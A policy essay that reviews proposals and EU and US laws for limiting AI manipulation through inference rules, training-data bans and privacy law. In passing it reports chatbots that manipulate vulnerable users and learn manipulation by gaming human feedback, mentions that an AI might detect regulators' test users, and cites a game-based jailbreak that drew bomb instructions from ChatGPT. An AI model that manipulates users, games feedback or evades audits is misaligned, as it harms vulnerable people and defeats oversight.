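If AI can infer information it isn't allowed to collect, lawmakers could regulate the inferences. Law professor Simon Chesterman proposes this in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026). He writes that a chatbot may infer that a user is lonely from her tone, her hesitation or the subjects she keeps returning to, even if she never says so. He argues that regulators should ask what data a company collected, but also whether its AI drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to influence the user. He calls this "inference protection" and does not want to ban AI companions.

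The proposal addresses a gap, since a rule about collection does not stop an AI from working out someone's weakness during a chat. Some inferences would also be easy to regulate. For example, Meta's Muse writes down users' unstated goals in a file that an inspector could read. The GDPR's definition of personal data is already broad enough to cover many such notes.

An inference is much harder to regulate when nobody writes it down. A model that answers a sad message gently has in some sense inferred that the writer is sad, but the gentle answer may be the only record of this. A check for explicit statements would catch few such inferences. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1-Sol's replies could reveal a user's condition without naming it. A ban on sensitive inferences would also do harm if it covered too much, for example by preventing a chatbot from noticing that a user may be suicidal.

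Chesterman's question about how a company uses inferences is the most promising of the three, because regulators could answer it without knowing what goes on inside the model. They could send a chatbot a thousand test users who sound lonely and a thousand who don't, then compare what it promotes to each group or how hard it pushes them to keep talking. Such a test might have exposed the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which gave bad advice mainly to vulnerable users. But the test would cover only the vulnerabilities that the testers thought of, and a capable AI might detect the test users.

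### Skladany's datarails

Rules on inference would leave an AI's general knowledge of human weaknesses intact. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes removing that knowledge through "datarails", which are bans on putting certain information into training data. Lawmakers would first exclude research in neuroscience and behavioral economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from rational choice. The ban would cover topics including loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), anchoring (the first number people hear affects their later estimates) and herd behavior.

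Skladany's main argument is that some banned information will always get past controls on what a model may say. A hacker got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb by asking it to play a game, and developers can't anticipate every such trick. It should be easier to keep the information out of the training data. Under Skladany's proposal, companies would have to document what they removed and disclose random samples of their training data, and governments could pay hackers to find banned knowledge in finished models.

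Knowledge of human weaknesses is harder to remove from training data than instructions for making bombs. Few texts contain the precise instructions a bomb requires, so a company can remove most of them, but human weaknesses appear in nearly everything people write. A model trained on sales emails, novels and arguments between couples can learn that "only two left" makes people hurry and that guilt makes them give in, without reading a paper on either. Salespeople knew such things long before economists studied them. Centaur also learned to predict people's choices from examples, not from theories that explain them. Training on users' reactions could teach a model such tactics too.

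Skladany concedes that AI might rediscover these weaknesses from the way people communicate, but thinks this is no reason to give up on datarails. He would be right if datarails had few drawbacks and made rediscovery slow or incomplete. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the banned research, then comparing how well they manipulate people. Until someone runs that test, the benefit is a guess. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it would be small for political persuasion, where filling a conversation with factual claims worked better than the psychological techniques a datarail would target. A model that can search the web could also look up the banned research, so datarails would have to cover search as well as training.

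Removing this knowledge would make chatbots considerably less useful. They would be worse at explaining to somebody why he keeps gambling, or why a shop displays a high crossed-out price next to the real one. Neuroscience also covers strokes, dementia and chronic pain, which people often ask chatbots about. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical research, public health and education, but he wants a firewall between specialized educational tools and the internet or other AI programs. A student could then learn about loss aversion from an approved tutor, but a person worried about a pushy salesman would get no help from an ordinary chatbot, even though the salesman could still read a book on behavioral economics.

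## What European law limits

Four European Union laws restrict what companies may do with data about people or how they may influence them, though the EU has nothing like Skladany's datarails and regulates inferences only in some cases. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers almost any automated use of information about identifiable people. The DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers online platforms and places extra duties on the largest ones. A regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. The AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, is the only one of the four that bans manipulation by AI systems as such.

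| Rule | What it forbids | Step | Routes it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: data minimization | Processing more data than the stated purpose needs, or keeping them longer | Collection, use, retention | Tailoring, live sensing, feedback training |
| GDPR: purpose limitation | Reusing data for an incompatible purpose | Use | Tailoring, feedback training |
| GDPR: lawful basis | Processing without consent, a legitimate interest or another accepted ground | Collection, inference, use | All four, but general models only where the training data identify people |
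| GDPR: special categories | Processing data that reveal health, politics, religion and the like, with some exceptions | Collection, inference, use | Tailoring, live sensing, feedback training |
| GDPR: right to object | Continuing direct marketing to someone who objects, and some other processing | Use | Tailoring, feedback training |
| DSA: advertising bans | Ads based on profiling with sensitive data, or on any profiling of minors | Use | Tailoring |
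| DSA: feed option | Offering only feeds based on profiling (very large services) | Use | Tailoring |
| DSA: deceptive design | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | Conduct | Any, if it shapes the interface |
| DSA: systemic risks | Leaving serious risks unexamined or unaddressed (very large services) | Conduct | Any |
| Political advertising regulation | Targeting people online without their explicit consent, or by profiling with sensitive data | Use | Tailoring |
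| AI Act: manipulation | Manipulative techniques, or exploiting certain vulnerabilities, where significant harm is likely | Conduct | Any |
| AI Act: emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from bodily signals at work or in education | Inference | Live sensing |

### The GDPR

The GDPR applies to live sensing and many inferences, as well as to stored records. It defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and processing includes collecting, analyzing and even deleting that data. A company processes personal data when it measures the tremor in a customer's voice, even if it discards the measurement a second later. It also does so when its chatbot notes that she seems lonely, even if the guess is wrong. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous information, so it doesn't stop a company from keeping and using lessons about persuasive nudges if nobody can trace them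 back to a user.

AI Now criticized data minimization because a company chooses its own purpose, and the purpose determines which data are necessary. The EU's Court of Justice has since made the principle somewhat stricter, in a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had received ads aimed at gay people although he had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. In October 2024, the court held that a platform may not use all the data it has about someone for targeted advertising without any limit on time or any distinction between types of data. It left national courts to decide what time limit is acceptable, so a wide range of less extreme practices remains open to argument.

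A company also needs a lawful basis for anything it does with personal data. The GDPR lists six, and three matter most here: the person's consent, the need to process the data to carry out a contract with them, and the company's legitimate interest. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful interest, such as improving its product, and must need the data to pursue it. The person's own interests and rights must also not outweigh the company's interest. On this basis, a company can lawfully use someone's data without their consent.

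For advertising, the Court of Justice largely closed off this option in July 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to personalize ads with their data without consent. It also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its product could outweigh users' interests, given how much data the company processed from other websites and apps. This doubt matters more for feedback training than the ruling on ads does, because companies that train an AI on users' reactions also do so to improve their product.

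Meta responded by offering Europeans a choice between paying for its networks and consenting to personalized ads. Consent is a weak limit on manipulation, since the people who are easiest to persuade are presumably also easy to persuade to click "agree". It also doesn't protect people like Ana, the night nurse, whose behavior a shop can predict from other nurses' data.

The rules are stricter for special categories of data, which include health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Companies may process these only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to facts that someone could infer from other data. A Lithuanian law required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online, and in 2022 the court held that the names were sensitive data because they could reveal sexual orientation.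 In 2024, it held that an online order for medicine from a pharmacy counts as health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

These rulings provide part of the protection against inferences that Chesterman wants, but the list of categories comes from the history of discrimination and omits traits a manipulator would look for, such as loneliness, debt, gullibility and weak self-control. An AI that infers depression from a voice message is processing health data, but it probably needs only an ordinary lawful basis to infer from the same message that the speaker can't resist a bargain.

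People can object to some processing of their data. A company must stop using someone's data for direct marketing if that person objects. A company that relies on legitimate interest to use the data for another purpose may continue despite the objection if it can show compelling grounds. The right to object can protect an individual from tailored ads but does little to limit feedback training.

The GDPR applies to chatbots. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, €5 million, partly because the company had no valid legal basis for processing its users' data. But the law has not stopped companies from training AI on what users write. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if a company passes the three-part test. The following spring, Meta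 began training its models on Europeans' public posts and on their questions to its chatbot, after giving them a chance to object. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order against the training on public posts.

### The DSA

The DSA's advertising rules are narrower than the GDPR's, but they apply even when users consent. Online platforms may not show anyone ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. If a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it may not show that user ads based on any profiling with their data. In 2024, after a complaint by civil society groups and questions from the European Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, because membership can reveal someone's politics or health.

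Platforms can still match ads to the page someone is reading. They can also show adults ads based on profiles that contain no sensitive data, if the GDPR allows it. An advertiser that cannot target people with depression might therefore still be able to target people who shop at three in the morning.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU also have to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. The rule has an effect only if people choose that version. Facebook and Instagram offered one but switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make users' choice permanent. The court also relied on the DSA's ban on platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise make it materially harder for them to decide freely. This ban requires no proof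 of harm, but it doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, so its role is smaller than its wording suggests.

Feedback training could fall under another duty of very large services. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, minors and users' mental health, and have to consider how their recommender systems and their handling of data contribute. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken these rules with addictive features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations. It said the company might have to change the basic design of its service. That goes further than any limit on data, because it concerns what a system does to people regardless of how it learned to do it. (The DSA also gives researchers some access to platforms'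 data, which helps them find such effects.)

The DSA's rules apply only partly to chatbots. Lawmakers adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote it for services that spread users' content to the public or search the web. A private conversation with a chatbot does neither. A chatbot built into a large social network falls under that network's duties, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. A chatbot that searches the web can also count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for a very large service.

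A chatbot classified as a very large search engine is subject to the duties on systemic risks but not to the bans on profiled advertising and deceptive design, which apply only to online platforms. A teenager therefore has more protection from a profiled ad in a social media feed than from the same ad below a chatbot's answer, even though the chatbot's provider may have much more data about her. The GDPR still applies to the chatbot but does not ban such ads outright.

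### Political advertising

Of the four laws, the political advertising regulation has the strictest rules on tailoring. An advertiser may use personal data to target political ads online only if the data came directly from the person and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with special categories of data, even with consent, and bans targeting anyone more than a year below voting age. It also requires labels that show who paid for an ad and whether it targets particular people.

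Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation applied. Meta followed in October 2025 and also dropped ads on social issues. Both companies complained that the rules were too hard to apply and left too much legal uncertainty. The law was meant to limit the use of data, but it led to the removal of nearly all paid political messages from some of the largest advertising services, including ads that used no personal data.

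The experiments suggest that tailoring adds only a little to political persuasion. If so, the withdrawal probably prevented far more persuasion than the limit on data would have. But much of this persuasion was presumably legitimate, such as a small party introducing its candidate. Parties can also still post unpaid content, which the platforms' recommender systems show to the people most likely to react to it.

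The regulation might also apply to chatbots. A party that paid for a chatbot to argue its case would probably be advertising. A company that quietly tuned its own chatbot to favor a policy, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, might also be advertising, if a regulator could show that the company designed the messages to influence a vote or legislation. That would be hard to show from a few sentences scattered over eight weeks.

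### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act regulates conduct by forbidding companies to sell or use AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Companies that violate these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

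The ban applies whether or not the AI has any data about its target, so it could cover a chatbot that deceives everyone in the same way. The company doesn't need to have intended to distort anyone's behavior; it's enough that the system does so. The Commission's guidelines on the ban mention AI systems that learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the chatbots of Williams and colleagues did.

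But the harm threshold excludes a lot of manipulation. Suppose a shopping assistant invents deadlines to sell a useless €40 supplement, and 13 in 100 users buy it, while 10 in 100 would have bought it from an honest assistant. With 10 million users, the invented deadlines produce 300,000 extra sales, worth €12 million. Each extra buyer has lost €40, which hardly counts as significant harm. A regulator could argue that the losses should be added together, since the Act also mentions harm to groups, but the company would dispute this.

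It would also be hard to prove that the deadlines influenced buyers, since nobody can tell which 300,000 of the 1.3 million bought the supplement because of them. To show that any did, the regulator would need a comparison between the two assistants, which usually only the company can run. Counting manipulative replies would show that the system used forbidden techniques, but not that these had changed anyone's decision. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found with Gemini that more manipulation doesn't always mean more influence.

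A rule on inputs avoids most of these difficulties. An inspector can show that a company used health data to choose its ads by examining its files and software, without finding a victim or reconstructing what anyone would otherwise have done. This is part of the appeal of the bright-line rules that AI Now prefers. Such rules could catch many small harms below the AI Act's threshold, while the Act could catch an AI that needs no data. Neither deals well with an AI that learns a person's weakness during a conversation and uses it to sell her something cheap.

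Lawmakers can also make rules on conduct easier to enforce by banning a type of product. According to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), members of the Parliament voted in June 2026 to ban "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. An inspector can recognize such an app without measuring how it affects anyone's decisions. A similar rule for manipulation would be harder to write, because a manipulative assistant may look just like a helpful one.

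The AI Act's closest rule to a limit on behavioral data collection covers emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or heartbeat. The Act bans this at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is legal, but anyone who uses it has to tell the people it is used on. The Act would therefore allow a shop to use a headset that reads a customer's pulse and pupils during a sales pitch, like those in Wei and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, telling people about the sensing did not clearly make the chatbot less effective.

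The definition also leaves out text, although chatbots learn about their users mostly from what they write. An AI that works out from someone's messages that she is desperate is therefore not doing emotion recognition under the Act. The Act treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. But Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the EU has postponed deadlines in the Act through amendments that took effect in July 2026.

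### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon loosen its limits on data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must still agree to the part that amends the GDPR. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026.

One dispute was over what counts as personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would no longer be personal for a company that couldn't identify the person behind it, even if another company could. Suppose an advertising firm receives a woman's browsing history under a random code. It may have no way to find out her name, but it can still work out that she gambles and show her an offer at midnight. If the law stopped treating such a history as personal data, the firm could use it to manipulate her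 without having to comply with the GDPR.

The Council refused to change the definition. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the change, and one of their heads, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But a new article on pseudonymization, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes, includes part of the idea. Cornelißen explains that pseudonymized data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them. If the recipient passed them on to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again, and it would always apply to firms that process data on another company's behalf. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the result as a relative definition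 of personal data, although the official definition stays the same.

How much this exempts depends on how hard it is to identify people. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, restates the Court of Justice's test, under which identification doesn't count as likely if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. Lermen and colleagues' experiment with forum users showed that AI is making identification easier. If courts take this into account, many coded records will remain personal data, and the new article will exempt less than companies hope.

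The other dispute was over the Commission's proposal that the GDPR state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have had to weigh that interest against people's rights and give everyone an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The data protection authorities supported the idea if it came with safeguards. The member states at first did not support it, and in April 2026 Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observed that by June, what was left of this and other reforms had mostly moved into guidance and the explanatory passages of the law, which don't bind anyone directly. In October, the provision came back as a full article.

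That article, 88bis, would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen writes that the balancing test would remain, and that safeguards and the GDPR's ordinary right to object would apply to all processing for AI. The training material could contain sensitive data only by accident. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the AI's answers and away from third parties. Under the June draft, this exception does not cover sensitive data that people give an AI while using it. If that wording is kept, a company could not use the exception to train on what users tell its chatbot about their illnesses.

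### The Council's reasons and noyb's objection

The Council's main argument is economic. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister who spoke for the Council because Ireland chaired the negotiations, said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", White reports. His colleague Helen McEntee promised that the EU would keep privacy standards high, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Another argument is legal certainty, since AI companies already rely on legitimate interest and an explicit rule would spare them years of lawsuits over whether they may. The Commission also argued, in reasoning the June draft reproduces, that processing personal data can benefit the public, for example when a company uses the data to find and remove bias in an AI or to make its answers safer.

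The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, argues that AI companies' commercial interests would now generally outweigh people's rights. The article would cover data that people entered decades ago, and people who have never been customers of an AI company. The GDPR already includes the right to object and the duty to take protective measures, so in noyb's view the Council has added no real safeguard. Schrems also expects the rule to help mainly Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have collected the most data, and to do little for European competitors.

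Whether noyb is right depends mostly on the balancing test. The group says that processing for AI would automatically be lawful, while Cornelißen reads the article as leaving the test in place. The June draft supports Cornelißen's reading, since under it a company's interest would give way where a person's rights outweighed it, particularly if that person was a child. The draft also left the GDPR's other rules untouched, so a company that wanted to train AI on ten-year-old chats would still have to show that this was compatible with its original purpose for collecting them. But the test is a weak safeguard, because each company applies it to itself and a regulator may check the result years later. Naming AI as a legitimate interest would also make it harder for a regulator to conclude that a company got the balance wrong.

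Some governments also objected. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real people's data and to anonymize it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to adding a rule for one technology to a law that had not named any. Germany had pressed for much looser rules, including a GDPR exemption for some companies, charities and individuals. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text. Opposing the package therefore did not necessarily mean wanting more privacy.

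The Council also decided that websites should still need consent for most tracking cookies, but widened the list of exceptions. One exception would let a site measure how well its ads work if it matches the ads only to the page and builds no profiles. This could make advertising without profiles slightly more attractive. But the Council dropped the Commission's plan to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, and oblige most websites to respect that choice. People would still have to refuse site by site, although a website would have to wait four months before asking again.

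### What the amendments would mean for manipulation

The Council's position would weaken data limits as a safeguard against manipulation, more for some uses of data than for others. The AI Act's bans and the DSA's advertising rules would not change. Tailoring might become somewhat easier, because the new article covers operating AI as well as developing it. A company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in letting its assistant build profiles of users, or even that an advertising system run by AI no longer needs the consent that the Court of Justice required in 2023. The second argument would be weak, since the court based its ruling on what users can reasonably expect, and people could still stop direct marketing by objecting to it.

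Feedback training is the more serious concern, because requiring users' consent could be a real obstacle to it. Companies have been doing this training in Europe without consent, so the article might change little at first. But the Court of Justice has never approved the practice, and its doubts in 2023 about product improvement as a justification left a fair chance that it would eventually rule against it. The article would make such a ruling much less likely. The right to object is a poor substitute for consent, since a large service can do without most users' data.

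General models of human behavior would remain about as unrestricted as they are now. Companies already build them from public text on the basis of legitimate interest, and the GDPR has never covered anonymous research data like those in Psych-101.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating with the Council only after that. Ströbele Romero reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 proposed amendments to work through and disagree about the aim. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the center-right, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They could still agree on a narrower article that allowed companies to train on public text without consent but required consent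 for training on users' conversations and reactions.

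## What United States bills and state laws would limit

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Twenty-two states had passed their own by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Congress has considered three major bills since 2022 without passing any. Most of these laws and bills require data minimization, but they don't all define it the same way.

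### Disclosed purposes and requested services

The weaker version of the limit lets a company collect whatever data it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, while the stricter version allows only the data it needs to provide the service a person asked for.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to improve his job application, and the company wants to keep the chat to learn what makes people come back. Under the weaker rule, the company can list "making our service more engaging" as a purpose in its privacy notice and keep the chat because it is relevant to that purpose. The stricter rule depends on what the man asked for, regardless of what the notice says, and the company can improve his application without studying what would bring him back. The company could argue that he asked for a chatbot that keeps improving, but it would have to persuade a regulator.

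The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues in *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn’t It* that the weaker rule rewards companies for listing as many purposes as possible in the broadest terms. Connecticut's attorney general has called that state's version of the rule an "exploitable standard". Business groups prefer the weaker rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* praises the versions in Kentucky, Texas and three other states as "balanced and workable", and argues that stricter standards could impede innovation.

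Two failed federal bills started from the stricter rule. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 would have limited companies to data they needed for a requested service or for a purpose listed in the bill. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 had a similar structure and also died in the House. A privacy lawyer said in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) that some of these efforts failed because lawmakers from California and elsewhere didn't want a federal law to override their states' privacy laws.

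Maryland has enacted the stricter rule. Since October 2025, companies there may collect only the personal data they need for a product or service the consumer requested. They may not sell sensitive data, and may collect or use it only when strictly necessary for the requested service.

| Measure | Test for ordinary personal data | Could the company keep chats to raise engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| SECURE Data Act (2026 bill) | Collection must fit the purposes the company disclosed | Yes, if it disclosed this, and probably even if it didn't |
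| Maryland's law | Collection must be necessary for the requested service; later use must fit the disclosed purposes | Probably, if it disclosed this, but hard to justify for sensitive data |
| ADPPA and APRA (failed bills) | Collection and use must be necessary for the requested service or a listed purpose | Depended on the list; the ADPPA's included research to improve a product |

Even the stricter laws might not stop the company. A chatbot has to collect a message to answer it, so a limit on collection does little, and the rule on later use matters more. For ordinary data, Maryland's rule on later use depends on what the company disclosed. The ADPPA would have let companies do internal research with data they already had in order to improve the product, and a company would surely describe training on users' reactions as such research.

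### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose a company discloses, and require consent to use data for an incompatible purpose. But the bill would not restrict collecting, using or keeping personal data for internal research to develop or improve a product. A company could therefore argue that it may train a chatbot on users' conversations regardless of its privacy notice.

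Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, which include precise location, data collected from anyone under 16, and data that disclose a person's religion, sexual orientation or health diagnosis. The list omits political opinions, which European law protects. A woman who tells a chatbot that she cries every night has not disclosed a diagnosis, so her message might not count as sensitive either. Biometric data count only if a company uses them to identify someone, so a company could measure a customer's pulse during a sales pitch without this consent. The exemption for product research covers all personal data, which could let companies process even sensitive data without asking for consent.

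The bill would let people opt out of targeted advertising, which it defines as advertising based on what someone does across unaffiliated websites and apps. This excludes ads that a company chooses based on activity within its own app. A chatbot company could therefore infer from a user's chats that he is worried about going bald and show him an ad for hair tonic, and he would have no right to opt out. The right to opt out of profiling would apply only when a company denies someone health care, housing or a job without any human involvement.

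The bill would also override any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", which would almost certainly include Maryland's data minimization rules.

### The June 2026 hearing

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. Its chair, Gus Bilirakis, said the patchwork of state laws confuses businesses and leaves people in states without such laws unprotected. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences between state laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, presented the bill as an alternative to the GDPR and said America's real competitor was China.

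Democrats objected mainly to the bill's override of state laws. Frank Pallone said Maryland would no longer be able to stop companies from selling its residents' sensitive information, and Californians would lose their right to delete their data from all data brokers in one step, Roll Call reported. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC called the bill a step back from earlier bipartisan bills on data minimization. In written testimony, Fitzgerald (2026) described an app she has to accept for her son to play soccer, and asked whether she was supposed to keep him from playing because she didn't want her data used to train AI.

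Some Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack wanted companies to get people's consent before sharing their data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through policies and clicks "yes" automatically.

The argument for uniform rules has some merit, because people in 28 states would gain rights they don't have now. These include the right to have a company delete its records about them, and a manipulator can't use a deleted record. But the bill would do little to limit what a company learns from its own users, which is what matters most with chatbots, and it would prevent states from doing more.

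The bill is unlikely to become law soon. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no formal action since its referral to committee in April. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan in September that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

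Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama have general privacy laws that take effect in 2027, and Vermont has a broader one that takes effect in 2028. Five states have amended their existing laws to add restrictions in areas such as children's data, facial recognition and sensitive inferences.

### New Jersey's A5607 and its model

Many of the chatbot bills introduced in early 2026 would ban selling chat logs or using what people tell a chatbot for advertising, and a few would restrict training on minors' data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

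New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, ban their sale, and generally require companies to delete them after two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It would also treat chatbots as products, so a company could be liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care.

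A5607 is based on the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill that Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The model bill's June version lets companies keep chat logs for five years, so New Jersey's limit is stricter. Lawmakers had introduced the model bill in seven states by the summer, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. Two House Democrats introduced a federal version in July, as MLex's *US House Democrats Foushee, Casar introduce 'People-First Chatbot Act'* (2026) reported.

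The model strictly limits tailoring. A company may not use chat logs to decide whether to show someone an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, even if the user consents. The logs include the current conversation, so a chatbot couldn't advertise boots to someone because they asked about hiking. A company also needs a user's consent and an express request before its chatbot may use personal data from outside the chat, such as purchases or location. Inferences about the user count as personal data, so Meta's Muse probably couldn't use its note about which users respond to nudges late at night unless the user had asked for something that required it.

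The model still leaves gaps. It defines an advertisement as something a brand pays the chatbot's provider to display, so a companion chatbot could use a lonely man's chats to sell him a more expensive subscription to itself. The chatbot could also reread his old chats to make its answers more persuasive, as long as it didn't profile his emotions.

The ban on emotional profiling covers some live sensing. A company may not process what users write to infer their emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities, unless it must do so to provide something they asked for. An exception for user safety also lets a chatbot detect that someone may be suicidal. The ban is close to the protection against inferences that Chesterman proposes and, like that proposal, is weak against inferences that nobody writes down. It also doesn't stop a chatbot from persuading people with dubious facts.

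The model legislation bans training on chats from users whom a company knows or should know to be under 18. Training on adults' chats requires their consent, and a company may not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing. The rule covers anything users tell a chatbot, whether or not it identifies them, so companies can't avoid it by removing names. In this respect the legislation is stricter than the GDPR.

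Even so, requiring consent might not stop feedback training at a large company. If only 1% of a service's 800 million users agreed, about 13 messages from each would be enough to repeat Meta's experiment with hearts. A company could also release whichever version brings the most people back, because the model's definition of training doesn't cover choosing between finished versions.

The two-year limit on keeping chats would change little, since a company can train on them long before then. It is also unclear whether an AI's summary of a user counts as a chat log.

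The limits on data collection would leave general models of human behavior largely unaffected, since companies could still train on public text and published experiments. The liability rules might help, because they apply regardless of how a chatbot learned to cause an injury. But they would do little about a chatbot that talks people into small bad purchases.

### Objections to the New Jersey bill

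Ross Barnes, the founder of an AI consulting firm, supports treating chatbots as products but told Giella that the rules should target how companies deploy and supervise them, without locking in today's technology. The bill's data limits are mostly consistent with his view, since they concern how companies use chats rather than how the models work.

Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* raises another objection, that the bill could reduce privacy. A company that is liable for any injury has a strong reason to monitor conversations for signs of danger, and stricter rules for minors give it a reason to check everyone's age. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes a similar argument against a different bill, under which adults would have to hand over identifying information to prove that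 they aren't minors. A5607 could thus lead companies to collect more data about their users while limiting how they may use it.

Companies may also challenge such laws in court. Winters and colleagues wrote their model law with recent industry lawsuits in mind and tried to make it withstand constitutional challenges.

A5607 passed its first committee on October 19, 2026, by a vote of five to one. In mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still needed approval from the full Assembly, the Senate and the governor. If Congress passed the SECURE Data Act in its present form, companies would argue that it overrides A5607's limits on data.

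### Limits on selling data

Some measures restrict who can obtain data without restricting the company that collected it. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* that members of Congress want to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban would make it harder for a swindler to buy a list of people who had asked a chatbot about memory loss, but the chatbot's provider would still have the list.

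Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran and three other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold is 100 people for genomes, 1,000 devices for precise location, and 10,000 people for health or financial data, including purchases. The rule carries out a 2024 order in which President Biden warned that these countries could use AI to analyze such data for "espionage, influence, kinetic, or cyber operations", and could use the data to improve their AI.

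Unlike most privacy laws, the rule covers data even after a company has anonymized or encrypted it. This makes sense if the danger is influence, which doesn't require knowing anyone's name. But the rule doesn't limit what American companies do with the same data, and it covers a chat log only if the log contains data of a listed type.

### Manipulation and privacy as reasons

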